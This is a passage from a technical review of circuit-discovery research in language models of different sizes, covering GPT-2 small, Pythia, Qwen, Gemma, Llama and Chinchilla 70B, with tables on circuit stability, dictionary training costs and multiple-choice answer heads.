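| IOI (GPT-2 small) | 0.87 | 0.54 |
| Greater-than (GPT-2 small) | 0.85 | 0.70 |
| Proportions (compiled) | 0.68 | 1.00 |
| List reversal (compiled) | 0.20 | 1.00 |

Someone who tuned ACDC on GPT-2 small would take replacement activations from corrupted prompts, and would then do worse than chance on the compiled list-reversal model. The best setting can therefore depend heavily on the model, though the compiled models are artificial and don't show what would happen on a larger language model.

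The argument for using GPT-2 small is that a method must first recover a known answer. If an algorithm cannot find the name movers in GPT-2 small, there is little reason to trust what it finds in a model that nobody has analysed by hand. This is a good reason to test methods on GPT-2 small first, but not to test them only there. The argument also assumes that the circuit found by hand is correct. Newer benchmarks score methods on several models.

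### How stable the circuits are

Méloux and colleagues tested how much automatically discovered circuits change when researchers vary the prompts or the method. They measured overlap with the Jaccard index:

overlap = connections in both circuits / connections in either circuit

In one test, Méloux and colleagues drew 100 new sets of prompts from the original set, with some prompts repeated and others left out, and used each set to search for a circuit. For IOI on GPT-2 small, the average overlap between two circuits was 0.67. Two circuits of 20 connections each would have this score if they shared 16 of their 24 distinct connections. The researchers tentatively suggest 0.8 as the minimum for calling a circuit stable.

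The choice of method can matter much more. On IOI, two versions of EAP-IG found circuits with 20 and five connections, only one of which appeared in both. Yet the circuits' predictions differed from the full model's on almost the same share of prompts, 11% and 10% respectively. Good performance therefore does not show that a circuit is the only possible one, or that another method would find the same one.

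For greater-than, they varied several choices at once and collected 330 circuits. Only seven connections appeared in more than 80% of them. The two most common link the MLPs in layers 9 and 10 (counting from zero) to each other and to the output, which fits the circuit found by hand well. The third most common comes from a head that is not listed in the original greater-than analysis but is one of the name movers in the IOI circuit.

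These tests used gradient-based methods and did not repeat the original IOI analysis, so they do not directly show that its 26 heads are wrong. Separate experiments, such as the copying test, also support the roles of the main heads. The exact list of connections, which ACDC's score depends on, has much weaker support.

Méloux and colleagues also conclude that circuits are less stable in larger models, based on a comparison with Llama 3.2 1B, which is about ten times the size of GPT-2 small. Their IOI results support this only in part:

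| Average overlap on IOI | Resampled prompts | Newly generated prompts | Paraphrased prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 0.67 | 0.88 | 0.89 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.39 | 0.86 | 0.88 |

The larger model is much less stable when the original prompts are resampled, but the two are nearly equal on new or paraphrased prompts.

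## Pythia: do circuits found in small models hold in larger ones?

GPT-2 small and Llama 3.2 1B differ in training data and design as well as size, so comparing them cannot show how size alone affects a circuit. The models in the Pythia family differ mainly in size. EleutherAI trained all of them, from 70 million to 12 billion parameters, on the same public collection of text, the Pile. It also released 154 checkpoints (copies of the weights saved during training) for each model. Eleven come from the first 512 training steps, and the rest from every thousandth step up to step 143,000. Each step covers about 2.1 million tokens, and the full run covers about 300 billion.

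Researchers can look for the same circuit in Pythia models of different sizes, or at different points in one model's training. Tigges, Hanna and colleagues wrote in *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (2024) that no other model family at the time offered checkpoints for so many sizes and training set-ups.

### Circuits across training and size

Tigges and colleagues looked for circuits at every checkpoint of the Pythia models from 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters, using four tasks that even small models can learn. Two were the IOI and greater-than tasks from the GPT-2 small studies. In the third, the model had to choose a pronoun that fits a name, such as "he" after "So Paul is such a good cook, isn't". In the fourth, it had to match a verb to its subject, such as "are" rather than "is" after "The keys on the cabinet".

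The researchers scored connections with EAP-IG, kept the highest-scoring ones and searched for the smallest circuit that preserved at least 80% of the full model's performance. Even with this faster method, the search took too much compute for the 6.9- and 12-billion-parameter models, so they measured only how well those models did the tasks.

All the models except the smallest ended training with about the same performance. The attention heads that perform the tasks also formed at similar points in training, regardless of model size. Induction heads formed soon after 2 billion tokens, and name mover heads formed between 2 and 8 billion, during or just before the rise in IOI performance.

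Individual heads did not always keep their roles during training. In the 160-million-parameter model, one head began to act as a name mover after about 4 billion tokens and abruptly stopped at about 30 billion. The model's main successor head, which promotes the next item in a sequence, such as "Friday" after "Thursday", lost that role late in training as another head took it over. Task performance stayed stable through these changes.

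To find out whether the algorithm had changed along with the heads, Tigges and colleagues worked out the IOI circuit at the end of training and divided it into three steps, which follow the same route as in GPT-2 small: induction and duplicate token heads, then S-inhibition heads, then name movers. At the last step, copy suppression heads also lower the logit of the repeated name. For each step, the researchers calculated:

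share explained = effect of disabling the expected heads / effect of disabling all heads that could act at that step

They repeated this at many checkpoints in models from 160 million to 2.8 billion parameters. Once the circuit had formed, the share of each step's effect that came from heads in the expected classes changed little. It was generally above 50%, and above 70% for the last step. This is good evidence that the main route stays the same, but at a share of 50%, heads outside the expected classes still account for half of that step's effect.

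The circuits also differed in detail. The 160-million-parameter model did the task without duplicate token heads, which the larger models used. Copy suppression heads helped Pythia choose the right name, whereas in GPT-2 small they made the right name less likely. GPT-2 small and the 160-million-parameter Pythia model are similar in size, so this difference must come from something other than size.

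Circuits in larger models contained more heads and MLPs, apparently because more heads shared each role. The correlation between model size and circuit size was 0.9 for greater-than, 0.72 for IOI and verb agreement, and 0.6 for pronouns. Each correlation was calculated from at most six models, and with six models, one as strong as 0.6 would arise by chance about one time in five. The trend is convincing for greater-than but only suggestive for the other tasks.

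### Grouped query attention

Pythia models use standard attention, in which every head has its own queries, keys and values. The value is the information that a head brings in from an earlier token. Many newer models use grouped query attention, in which several heads have separate queries but share keys and values. Qwen2.5-7B, for example, has 28 query heads in each layer but only four key-value heads, so seven query heads share each one. Sharing saves memory because a model stores the keys and values of earlier tokens while it generates text.

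*Architecture, Not Scale*, a single-author preprint from May 2026, argues that this design choice affects circuits more than model size does. It compares three Pythia models with three Qwen2.5 models on IOI, induction (copying from repeated random tokens), and recall of facts such as the capital of France. The test disables heads one at a time in order of importance, starting with the most important, and counts how many must be disabled before the model loses 80% of its performance.

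| Model | Query heads disabled each time | IOI | Induction | Factual recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 1 | 5 | no working circuit | 135 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 1 | 2 | 22 | 50 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 1 | 3 | 28 | 93 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 7 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 6 | 1 | 6 | 1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 7 | 1 | 6 | 1 |

The preprint concludes that circuits are far more concentrated under grouped query attention, but much of the difference comes from its counting method. Disabling one key-value head in Qwen2.5 disables all six or seven query heads that share it. Breaking IOI therefore means disabling six or seven query heads in Qwen2.5, but only two to five in Pythia. For induction, six steps in Qwen2.5-7B could disable up to 42 query heads, compared with 28 in Pythia-6.9B.

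The difference in factual recall is still large after this correction. The figures in the table are for facts that every model in a family knew. On the larger set of facts that Pythia-6.9B knew, disabling four heads was enough, so Pythia's result depends heavily on which facts the test includes. Qwen2.5 gave the same result on both sets.

The preprint also reports an abrupt change in factual recall between Qwen2.5-0.5B and Qwen2.5-1.5B, which it calls a phase transition. Disabling every head in the first layer cut accuracy by 36% in the 0.5B model, 97% in the 1.5B model and 93% in the 7B model. Three models are too few to locate a critical size or to show that the change is abrupt. For the smallest model, the preprint's text says breaking the circuit took eight steps, but its results table says one.

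The meaning of the first-layer result is also unclear. Performance did not fall when the control tests disabled heads in other layers, but those tests don't show whether the first-layer heads belong to a circuit for recalling facts or whether the larger models need them for nearly everything. A simple check would be to disable the first-layer heads and see whether the model can still predict ordinary text.

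Another weakness of the IOI results is that even the full models gave the right name only a slightly higher logit than the wrong one. Their average logit differences ranged from 0.29 to 1.37, compared with 3.56 for GPT-2 small in the original study, which used different prompts.

Pythia and Qwen2.5 also differ in training data, tokenizer and training method, and the preprint acknowledges that isolating the effect of grouped query attention would require matched models trained with and without it. The preprint also suggests that large deployed models may be easier to analyse than researchers assume, since most use this or a similar design, but the evidence for that is weak. If the design does change how circuits are arranged, though, results from Pythia may not carry over to newer models, even those of the same size.

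### Different circuits for the same computation

When a larger model's circuit contains different parts from a smaller one's, the two models may use different mechanisms, or the search may have picked different parts of the same mechanism. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* examines this problem within each of five Pythia models. The main task is to copy a word from earlier in the prompt. The prompt contains five random words, a target word, ten more random words and then the first five again, so the correct next word is the target.

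The Darmstadt group used ACDC to find its 75 circuits. It ran three searches in each frequency band, keeping the task fixed but generating new prompts for each search. The table shows how the results changed with model size. Overlap is the Jaccard index for circuits from the same band, and the last column gives the accuracy of the connections common to all bands as a share of the full circuit's accuracy.

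| Model | Connections in model | Connections in circuit (approx.) | Overlap | Accuracy kept by common connections |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 1,324 | 410 | 0.80 | 71% |
| Pythia-160M | 11,467 | 1,410 | 0.59 | 67% |
| Pythia-410M | 80,581 | 3,550 | 0.45 | 53% |
| Pythia-1B | 10,009 | 910 | 0.48 | 45% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 80,581 | 2,260 | 0.39 | 14% |

Circuits from the same band worked almost equally well on each other's prompts, even in the largest model, where they shared far fewer connections. Circuits from different bands overlapped slightly less than those from the same band, which could suggest that the model handles rare and common words differently. To test this, the group took the connections that appeared in only one band's circuits and added them to those the bands shared. The added connections improved performance on the other bands 81% to 97% as much as on their own. Connections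 found in at least three of the five prompt conditions recovered nearly all of the full circuits' accuracy in every model above 70 million parameters.

The circuits were not fully interchangeable. In the 1.4-billion-parameter model, circuits found with common words scored 71.7% on rarer words, while circuits found with rarer words scored 92.1% on common ones. The group attributes this difference to circuit size, since the rare-word circuits were larger and contained most of the connections in the common-word circuits. In a smaller test on subject-verb agreement, circuits also differed in structure but worked across word-frequency bands, without this imbalance.

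A test that finds no difference might be too insensitive to detect one. The group therefore trained small transformers to follow two rules that rely on different components, and its method detected the difference. This makes the main result more credible, but the method could still miss differences within individual attention heads or MLPs.

These results make circuits harder to compare across model sizes, because a larger model may use the same mechanism even when a search finds different connections. A single search is also weaker evidence of which connections matter as models grow, because repeated searches agree less. Tigges and colleagues found that larger models had more stable circuits, but they compared which heads and MLPs appeared at successive checkpoints, and those can stay the same while the connections between them change.

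The table also shows that circuit size doesn't always increase with parameter count. The 1-billion-parameter model has fewer layers and heads than the 410-million one, and its circuits have about a quarter as many connections. Circuit size also depends on the search method. To reach half of the full model's accuracy, EAP-IG needed 1.5 times as many connections as the ACDC circuits had in the smallest model, and five times as many in the largest. Some of the growth that Tigges and colleagues found with EAP-IG could therefore come from the method rather than the models.

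The full set of searches took about 736 GPU-hours, even though the models were small. This much compute limited how many repeats and settings the group could try.

### Google DeepMind's use of Pythia

Company researchers with access to much larger models have also chosen Pythia. Kramár and colleagues at Google DeepMind wanted a faster way to patch very large models such as Chinchilla 70B, but they tested their method on Pythia models from 410 million to 12 billion parameters to show that it works across a range of sizes.

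The AtP* method corrects two weaknesses of attribution patching. When an attention weight is close to its limit, AtP* recalculates the weight exactly and uses the gradient only for the rest of the model. When a component's direct and indirect effects nearly cancel, AtP* blocks the gradient through one layer at a time and averages the sizes of the resulting estimates. This needs an extra backward pass for each layer.

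Testing such an approximation takes far more compute than using it, because researchers have to measure the true effects by exact patching to find which important components it missed. For this reason, Kramár and colleagues used only a few sets of prompts, and many of their tests used a single pair. They also chose a factual prompt pair that the 410-million-parameter model would do well on, so the smallest model limited the choice of task here too.

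Standard attribution patching found the most important components with fewer runs than the alternatives, and AtP* improved on it further. The main plots are for the 12-billion-parameter model, but the comparison also covers the smaller ones. Kramár and colleagues expect similar results in other model families but cannot rule out different behaviour in models as large as the strongest available. Their experiments show that a search method can work at 12 billion parameters, but they did not test whether the components it finds carry out the same algorithm as those in a smaller model.

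### How far the results extend to much larger models

The best evidence that an algorithm found in a small model also appears in larger ones is the IOI analysis by Tigges and colleagues, which covers models from 160 million to 2.8 billion parameters, a 17.5-fold range. Llama 3.1 405B is about 145 times the size of the largest of these models, so a claim about it would have to extend the trend much further than anyone has measured in Pythia.

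There is a reasonable argument that some circuits persist in larger models. Tigges and colleagues suggest that models learn the most frequently useful skills first, which would explain why Pythia models of different sizes learned the same tasks at similar times from the same data. Repeated names and number sequences are common in almost any large collection of text, so a much larger model would probably also learn to handle them early. It might then use an algorithm similar to the small models', perhaps spread over more heads.

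But even within Pythia, a trend can change just above the sizes where researchers have looked for circuits. Models from 410 million to 2.8 billion parameters learned IOI fastest, while the 6.9- and 12-billion-parameter models learned it about as fast as the 160-million-parameter model. Researchers would not have predicted this from the results up to 2.8 billion alone. The finding is about learning speed rather than the final algorithm, but it shows the risk of extrapolating to models 100 times larger.

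The choice of tasks is a more serious limitation. Tigges and colleagues needed tasks that small models could do, and performance on them barely improved with size. They think it very possible that harder tasks, which allow a wider range of solutions, would show different trends. Small models lack many of the abilities that make large models important to study. In the Chinchilla family, for example, only the 70-billion-parameter model could answer multiple-choice questions, so there was no circuit in a smaller model to compare.

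A circuit found in a small Pythia model is a good first hypothesis about the circuit in a larger one, if the task is simple and both models can do it. Researchers can test it by patching the corresponding heads, which takes fewer runs than a full search. The Pythia results provide almost no evidence about the circuits for abilities that only the larger model has.

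## Gemma 2 2B and the small Llama models: how available tools set the size studied

The Pythia studies traced circuits through attention heads and MLPs, which every transformer already has. Tracing a circuit made of features requires feature dictionaries, generally at least one per layer, which someone has to train first. Most researchers rely on dictionaries that others have published, so they study the models those dictionaries cover. For attribution graphs in 2025, the first such models were Google's Gemma 2 2B and Meta's Llama 3.2 1B.

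### The circuit-tracer library

Anthropic first built attribution graphs for its own closed-weight models, including Claude 3.5 Haiku. In May 2025 it released circuit-tracer, a free library that builds the same kind of graph for open-weight models. The library initially supported Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B, and by August it also supported Alibaba's Qwen3 4B.

Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025) divide this kind of research into four steps: training the dictionaries, finding the circuit, displaying and labelling it, and testing it by changing features. Their library, *circuit-tracer*, handles the last three. They left out training because other libraries already did it and it takes a lot of compute. A user names a model and a published set of transcoders, then enters a single prompt.

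The paper gives 14 billion parameters as the library's upper limit, compared with 2 billion for earlier open-source work. In 2024, Dunefsky and colleagues trained transcoders for models of up to 1.4 billion parameters. The new limit seems to depend more on which transcoders existed than on GPU memory. The team had trained per-layer transcoders, each of which reproduces one MLP, for every dense Qwen3 model below 32 billion parameters, and the largest of those models has 14 billion. The library needs the whole model on one GPU, but a 32-billion-parameter model takes 64 GB at 16-bit precision and would fit on an 80 GB card. Transcoders are often much larger than the model itself, so the library keeps most of their weights on disk and loads them when needed.

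*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* reports that building a graph takes seconds for the 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen3 model and a minute or two for the 14-billion-parameter one, so time was not the obstacle either. It limits the work by tracing back from only the 7,500 most influential features.

Small models are also much easier to use. When the paper came out in November 2025, researchers had three ways to run the library:

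| Where it runs | Models | GPU needed |
|---|---|---|
| Neuronpedia website | Gemma 2 2B, Qwen3 4B | None |
| Google Colab, free version | Gemma 2 2B | None (Google lends one with 15 GB) |
| The researcher's own machine | All supported models | 15 GB for Gemma 2 2B, up to 40 GB for larger models |

Neuronpedia is an open-source platform for exploring features and building graphs in a browser. Its users had generated more than 7,000 attribution graphs by August 2025. Gemma 2 2B had published dictionaries and could also run on free hardware, so the dictionaries alone may not explain why people chose it. The toolmakers also had reason to start with a model that most people could run.

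Some teams train their own dictionaries. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) trained transcoders for Gemma 3 4B on a dataset the team assembled, and Goodfire trained a cross-layer transcoder for its greater-than study. Both still used models with no more than about 4 billion parameters, within the range of sizes the library already supported.

### From Dallas to Austin

A model can name the capital of the state containing Dallas in two ways. It can work out that the state is Texas and then recall the capital of Texas, or it can use a direct association between Dallas and Austin. The answer is the same, so only the model's internals can show which it used. Anthropic's researchers had already found the two-step route in their own models. Hanna and colleagues looked for it in Gemma 2 2B using a cross-layer transcoder with 2.5 million features:

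1. They built a graph for "Fact: The capital of the state containing Dallas is" and labelled its features by hand. Several of the features at the word "Dallas" represented Texas.
2. They built a second graph for the same sentence with "Oakland" in place of "Dallas", and found features that represented California.
3. They ran the Dallas prompt again, multiplying the Texas features by −4 and setting the California features to ten times their original value. They confined these changes to layers 16 to 21.
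4. They compared the model's predictions with and without the changes.

On the reworded prompt "Fact: The state containing Dallas has its capital in", the probability of "Austin" fell from 44.1% to 8.7%, and "Sacramento" became the most likely answer at 30.3%. This is good evidence that Gemma can use a representation of the state to choose the capital.

Swapping the Texas features for California ones is weaker evidence about how much the model normally relies on its representation of Texas. Features are never negative in an ordinary run, so multiplying the Texas features by −4 does more than remove them, and the California features were also far stronger than usual. Setting the Texas features to zero and adding nothing would be a better test. If "Austin" remained likely, the model would probably have another route to the answer.

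*The Circuits Research Landscape* (Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) reports signs of such a route in a Gemma 2 2B graph for the reworded prompt. One path runs from Dallas through Texas features to features that promote "Austin", while others go straight from Dallas to Austin. The model therefore seems to combine the two-step method with a direct association.

However, a shortcut in a graph does not always correspond to one in the model. *Cross Layer Transcoders Are Incentivized to Learn Unfaithful Circuits*, a one-week research project, tested cross-layer transcoders on a toy model with a known mechanism. The transcoders could turn a multi-step circuit into a sum of single-step circuits that gave the same output. The training penalty on feature activity can encourage this, because a feature that writes directly to a late layer can make the intermediate features unnecessary. The project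 found only preliminary evidence of the same problem in real language models.

If cross-layer transcoders tend to hide intermediate steps, a Texas step that still appears in the graph is more credible, especially when changing it also changes the answer. A direct path from Dallas to Austin is less credible without other evidence. One check would be to rebuild the graph with per-layer transcoders, whose features cannot skip layers in this way.

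The graphs also leave out part of the Texas route. The Texas features are active at "Dallas", but the model produces its answer at the end of the sentence, so attention heads have to move the information there. Ordinary attribution graphs do not explain why the heads attended to that word. OpenMOSS, a group at Fudan University, has extended the method with a dictionary for attention. According to *Interp Explorer, Circuit Tracing w/ Attention, and Weight-Sparse Transformers* (Lin, Chanin and Hanna, 2026), Neuronpedia can now build these fuller graphs for Qwen3 1.7B, including one for the Dallas example. The more complete method therefore began on a model smaller than Gemma 2 2B.

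### Which models have transcoders now

The 14-billion-parameter limit did not last long. In December 2025 Google DeepMind (2025) released Gemma Scope 2, a collection of dictionaries for the whole Gemma 3 family, which extends to 27 billion parameters. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) describes sparse autoencoders and per-layer transcoders for every layer of all five model sizes. The team trained cross-layer transcoders only for the two smallest models, with 270 million and 1 billion parameters.

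By May 2026, circuit-tracer's list of supported models included the Gemma 3 transcoders, according to the *circuit-tracer* page on PyPI, the public index of Python software. That page belongs to a copy of the project outside the original code repository, so its list may not match the original exactly. The table combines this list with Neuronpedia's list of releases from late 2026.

| Model | Published transcoders | Attribution graphs possible? |
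|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | Per-layer and cross-layer | Yes |
| Gemma 2 2B | Per-layer and cross-layer | Yes |
| Qwen3, 0.6B to 14B | Per-layer | Yes |
| GPT-OSS 20B | Cross-layer | Yes |
| Gemma 3, 270M and 1B | Per-layer and cross-layer | Yes |
| Gemma 3, 4B to 27B | Per-layer | Yes |
| Olmo 3 32B | None listed (sparse autoencoder only) | No |
| Llama 3.3 70B | None listed (sparse autoencoder only) | No |

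The largest model in the table has a sparse autoencoder, which is the wrong kind of dictionary for tracing circuits. It can show that a feature for Texas is active at one point in a model but, unlike a transcoder, it does not show how the next MLP turns that feature into others.

Researchers can also build circuits from sparse autoencoders, as they did before transcoders were available. They need autoencoders for many layers, and must either test the features one by one or approximate their effects. Goodfire released a single sparse autoencoder for Llama 3.3 70B, which lets researchers look for features in the model and change them but isn't enough to trace a circuit from the prompt to the answer.

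The practical limit for attribution graphs with published transcoders is therefore 27 billion parameters, one-fifteenth the size of Llama 3.1 405B. At that size, the model alone takes 54 GB at 16-bit precision, and the Gemma 3 family works only with a version of circuit-tracer described on PyPI as experimental, slower and less memory-efficient. The transcoders come in two widths, with about 16,000 or 262,000 features per layer. The wider ones give more detail, but a researcher studying a large model may have to use the narrower ones to keep the computation manageable.

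*Hierarchical Sparse Circuit Extraction from Billion-Parameter Language Models* (2026) claims to have gone much further, training cross-layer transcoders for nine models, the largest a "Llama-70B". Two of its figures give good reason to doubt this. It says that its models span four orders of magnitude in size, but the models it lists run from 117 million to 70 billion parameters, a factor of about 600. It also says that the 70-billion model was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, but Meta's first 70-billion model was trained on 2 trillion. The 1.4 trillion figure matches the largest model in Meta's first Llama family, which had 65 billion parameters. Without published dictionaries that others can test, the paper is not good evidence that cross-layer tracing works at 70 billion parameters.

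### What it costs to train a dictionary

The cost of a dictionary depends heavily on its type. Each feature has an encoder, a vector that determines when the feature is active, and at least one decoder, a vector that it adds to the output. A per-layer transcoder has one decoder per feature. In a cross-layer transcoder, a feature needs a separate decoder for its own layer and every later one. With F features in each of L layers, and vectors of length d, the parameter counts are:

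per-layer total = 2 · F · d · L

cross-layer total = F · d · L + F · d · L(L + 1)/2

The number of parameters in a cross-layer transcoder grows roughly with the square of the number of layers. Gemma 2 2B has 26 layers and vectors of length 2,304. The smaller of its two published cross-layer transcoders has 16,384 features per layer, which gives a total of 14.2 billion parameters, more than five times as many as the model itself.

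Training also needs memory for the optimiser, the procedure that updates the parameters. Lindsey and colleagues found that they could store a dictionary's parameters at 16-bit precision, but training became unstable unless the optimiser's records stayed at 32-bit. The standard optimiser, Adam, keeps two such records per parameter, so each parameter takes 10 bytes, 2 for its value and 8 for the records.

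The table applies these figures to dictionaries with 16,384 features per layer. The GPU-hours are rough estimates for one billion tokens of training text. They are based on six arithmetic operations per parameter per token, a common rule of thumb, and an Nvidia H100 performing 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second, about 40% of its maximum.

| Model | Type | Parameters | Training memory | H100-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
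| Llama 3.2 1B | Per-layer | 1.1 billion | 11 GB | 4 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | Cross-layer | 5.1 billion | 51 GB | 21 |
| Gemma 2 2B | Per-layer | 2.0 billion | 20 GB | 8 |
| Gemma 2 2B | Cross-layer | 14.2 billion | 142 GB | 59 |
| Gemma 3 27B | Per-layer | 10.9 billion | 109 GB | 46 |
| Gemma 3 27B | Cross-layer | 177 billion | 1,775 GB | 740 |

These estimates leave out gradients, stored activations, the compute needed to run the language model itself, and any failed attempts. On the other hand, code that skips inactive features can considerably reduce the number of operations. Based on these estimates, GPU time for a single run does not seem to be the main barrier at small sizes. Training a cross-layer transcoder for Gemma 2 2B would take far fewer GPU-hours than the 736 that the Darmstadt group used to search for circuits in Pythia.

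Memory is a bigger problem. The larger published dictionary for Gemma 2 2B has 2.5 million features, six times as many as the one in the table, so training it would take about 850 GB of memory, or eleven 80 GB cards. Laboratory machines commonly hold eight. Lindsey and colleagues warn that once a dictionary no longer fits on one machine, slow connections between machines can severely reduce training speed. Per-layer transcoders are easier to handle because researchers can train them one layer at a time.

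Storage is another constraint. Researchers usually shuffle the training examples, which means saving the activations first. Llama 3.2 1B has 16 layers and vectors of length 2,048, and a transcoder needs both the input and the output of each MLP. At two bytes per number, that comes to:

16 · 2,048 · 2 · 2 = 131,072 bytes per token

One billion tokens would therefore take about 131 terabytes, which matches Lindsey and colleagues' figure of more than 130. Most researchers instead save a smaller batch of activations, shuffle it and refill it as they go. Skipping the shuffling had little effect on the final dictionary, although it made training less stable.

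A team also has to train more than one dictionary to get a good one. The settings that control sparsity interact, and a poor combination leaves many features that never activate. A public release requires even more dictionaries, because different users need different versions. For each layer of each Gemma 3 model, McDougall and colleagues trained transcoders at two widths and two levels of sparsity, with and without an added linear connection from input to output. They then adapted each transcoder to the instruction-tuned version of the model. This makes 992 transcoders for the 62 layers of Gemma 3 27B, not counting a more detailed set for four of the layers.

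Google DeepMind made cross-layer training more practical in several ways. Its code skipped inactive features, so computing time grew roughly in proportion to the number of layers rather than its square. The team also started from per-layer dictionaries it had already trained and split the decoder weights across many devices. But the number of parameters still grew with the square of the number of layers, and even this well-equipped team released cross-layer transcoders only for models with up to 1 billion parameters. The cross-layer transcoder listed for GPT-OSS 20B is an exception, although that model is a mixture of experts with only 24 layers, far fewer than Gemma 3 27B.

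Because of these costs, a published dictionary has a lot of influence on later work. A research group that wants to study one behaviour in Gemma 2 2B can start the same day. To study it in a 70-billion-parameter model, the group would first have to complete a large engineering project, and the resulting graphs might not be readable.

### Models fixed by a benchmark

Benchmarks influence model choice in a similar way, even for methods that need no dictionary. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues released the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB) in 2025 to compare methods on the same tasks and models. Its circuit track uses the IOI task, arithmetic, simple multiple-choice questions and school science questions from the ARC dataset. The pretrained models are GPT-2 small, Qwen2.5 0.5B, Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B. The track omits the smaller models from tasks they cannot do.

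Researchers who want to compare a new method with published scores have to run it on these models. The benchmark has no scores for 70-billion-parameter models, so testing one would mean rerunning all the competing methods. This encourages researchers to stay at or below 8 billion parameters, even when they have the hardware for larger models.

MIB is still a broader test than GPT-2 small alone, since its models differ in design and training data as well as size. Testing every method on the same models also makes the scores comparable. But a method can rank highly without anyone knowing whether it works on a much larger model.

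### Are circuits in small models less interesting?

Researchers from Anthropic, Decode, EleutherAI, Goodfire and Google DeepMind published a joint post, *The Circuits Research Landscape*, in August 2025. They reported that other groups had reproduced many of the findings from the original attribution-graph work. But they wrote that the behaviours and mechanisms found in small models were "often less 'exciting'" than those in Claude 3.5 Haiku, and that work to extend the tools to larger models was under way.

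This is an informed opinion, not a measurement. The group included people who had worked on both the Haiku study and the open-source replications, so they were well placed to compare the two. But they did not define "exciting" or run the same prompts through models of different sizes.

The most likely explanation is that small models can do less, which also limited the choice of tasks in the Pythia studies. The Haiku study examined behaviours such as planning ahead. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* supports this explanation for Qwen3 models, as its title indicates. If the explanation is right, better dictionaries for Gemma 2 2B would not make up for the model's limited abilities.

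The tools could also be partly responsible. Lindsey and colleagues say that researchers often cannot trace the important circuits because the graphs contain too many error nodes, which stand for whatever the transcoders failed to reproduce. A small model might therefore contain interesting mechanisms that its dictionary misses. Surprising discoveries were also less likely because many early studies set out to repeat known results, as Hanna and colleagues did with the Dallas prompt.

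Research on small models has produced some new findings too. The joint post describes work by Hanna and Mueller on how Llama 3.2 1B reads ambiguous sentences. In "Because the suspect changed the file", "the file" could be what the suspect changed, as in "Because the suspect changed the file, he was arrested", or the subject of the next clause, as in "Because the suspect changed the file was discarded". The researchers found features that mark the end of a clause and features that mark the subject of a sentence. When they altered these features, the model continued the sentence differently. A 1-billion-parameter model was large enough for this question because it could already read the sentence both ways.

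## Chinchilla 70B: a company team applies the standard methods to a large model

*Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?* (Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) was an early test of whether circuit methods work on a large model. The team, at Google DeepMind, studied Chinchilla 70B, one of the company's closed-weight models, with much the same tools that others had used on GPT-2 small. They examined how the model picks the letter of the right answer in a multiple-choice test, a task that smaller Chinchilla models could not do.

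### Why the task needed a large model

The questions came from MMLU. Each prompt gave a question and four options labelled (A) to (D), and ended with "Answer: (" so that the next token should be a letter. A model has to identify the right option and then find its letter. To separate these steps, Lieberum and colleagues scored three Chinchilla models in two ways, by the letter each model ranked highest and by the answer text it ranked highest.

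| Model | Accuracy by letter | Accuracy by text |
|---|---|---|
| Chinchilla 1B | 25% | 27% |
| Chinchilla 7B | 26% | 32% |
| Chinchilla 70B | 68% | 65% |

The two smaller models did about as well as random guessing when scored by letter. The 7B model did slightly better when scored by text, at 32%, which suggests that it knew some answers but could not match them to letters. After correcting for guessing, that score corresponds to knowing only about 9% of the answers.

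An artificial test that requires no knowledge gives clearer evidence. It asks, for example, which option corresponds to "concent", and one of the four options is "concent". Only the 70B model did better than chance. The team also measured the loss:

loss = −ln(probability of the right letter)

The smaller models' average loss was ln 4, or about 1.39, the same as that of a model that gives each of the four letters a probability of 25%. They had learned to answer with A, B, C or D, but not to choose the correct letter.

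The 7B model therefore had no working circuit for the team to study. The family had no model between 7 and 70 billion parameters, so the task may have needed fewer than 70 billion. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022) describes a similar jump in DeepMind's earlier Gopher family, where the 7B model scored near chance on MMLU and the next size up was 280B.

Lieberum and colleagues think the ability to answer multiple-choice questions probably appeared only in the largest model because such questions are rare in the training data, not because the task is inherently hard for a neural network to learn. If so, a much smaller model could learn it from more examples.

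### From 5,200 components to 45

Chinchilla 70B has 80 layers, each with 64 attention heads and one MLP, for a total of 5,120 heads and 80 MLPs. The team narrowed these down before patching anything. A model computes its logits by rescaling the final residual stream and multiplying it by a fixed matrix, called the unembedding matrix. Since the stream is a sum of the components' outputs, each component's direct contribution is:

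contribution to logits = unembedding matrix · component's output / scale of the final stream

One forward pass per prompt is enough to calculate this for every component. A component that raises all four letters equally does not help the model choose between them, so the team subtracted the average:

net direct effect = contribution to the right letter − average contribution to the four letters

Suppose a head adds 2 to the right letter's logit and nothing to the other three. Its net direct effect is 2 minus the average of 0.5 across the four letters, or 1.5. A head that adds 2 to all four has a net direct effect of zero, even if it helps the model answer with a letter.

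The team averaged these effects over 128 prompts from six topics on which Chinchilla did particularly well. 45 components (32 heads and 13 MLPs) accounted for 80% of the summed positive direct effect. They make up less than 1% of the model's components, but the 13 MLPs are 16% of its MLPs. The sum excludes components that push against the correct letter.

The team then patched only those 45 components, one at a time, with values from a second question, and measured how much the logit of that question's correct letter changed. Patching all 45 together recovered most of the model's performance on the second question.

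This shortcut greatly reduced the number of runs, but it favours components near the end of the circuit. A component that works only by influencing later ones may have almost no direct effect, so it would not be selected for patching. The LessWrong post *correct answer features cannot explain multiple choice*, which analyses Llama 3 models using a similar list of heads, acknowledges that such a list is incomplete for this reason.

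### How the model picks the letter

Lieberum and colleagues sorted the heads by where they attend from the final token. The "correct letter" heads attend to the right answer's letter and raise its logit. Some heads attend mostly to one fixed letter, and others attend to all four about equally. A group of late heads seems to amplify information that is already present. The boundaries between the groups are not sharp.

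Most of the 13 MLPs are also specialised. Each strongly supports one or two letters when those are correct, and has little effect or even harms performance when another letter is correct. The model's general ability to answer these questions therefore seems to come partly from components that each handle only some cases.

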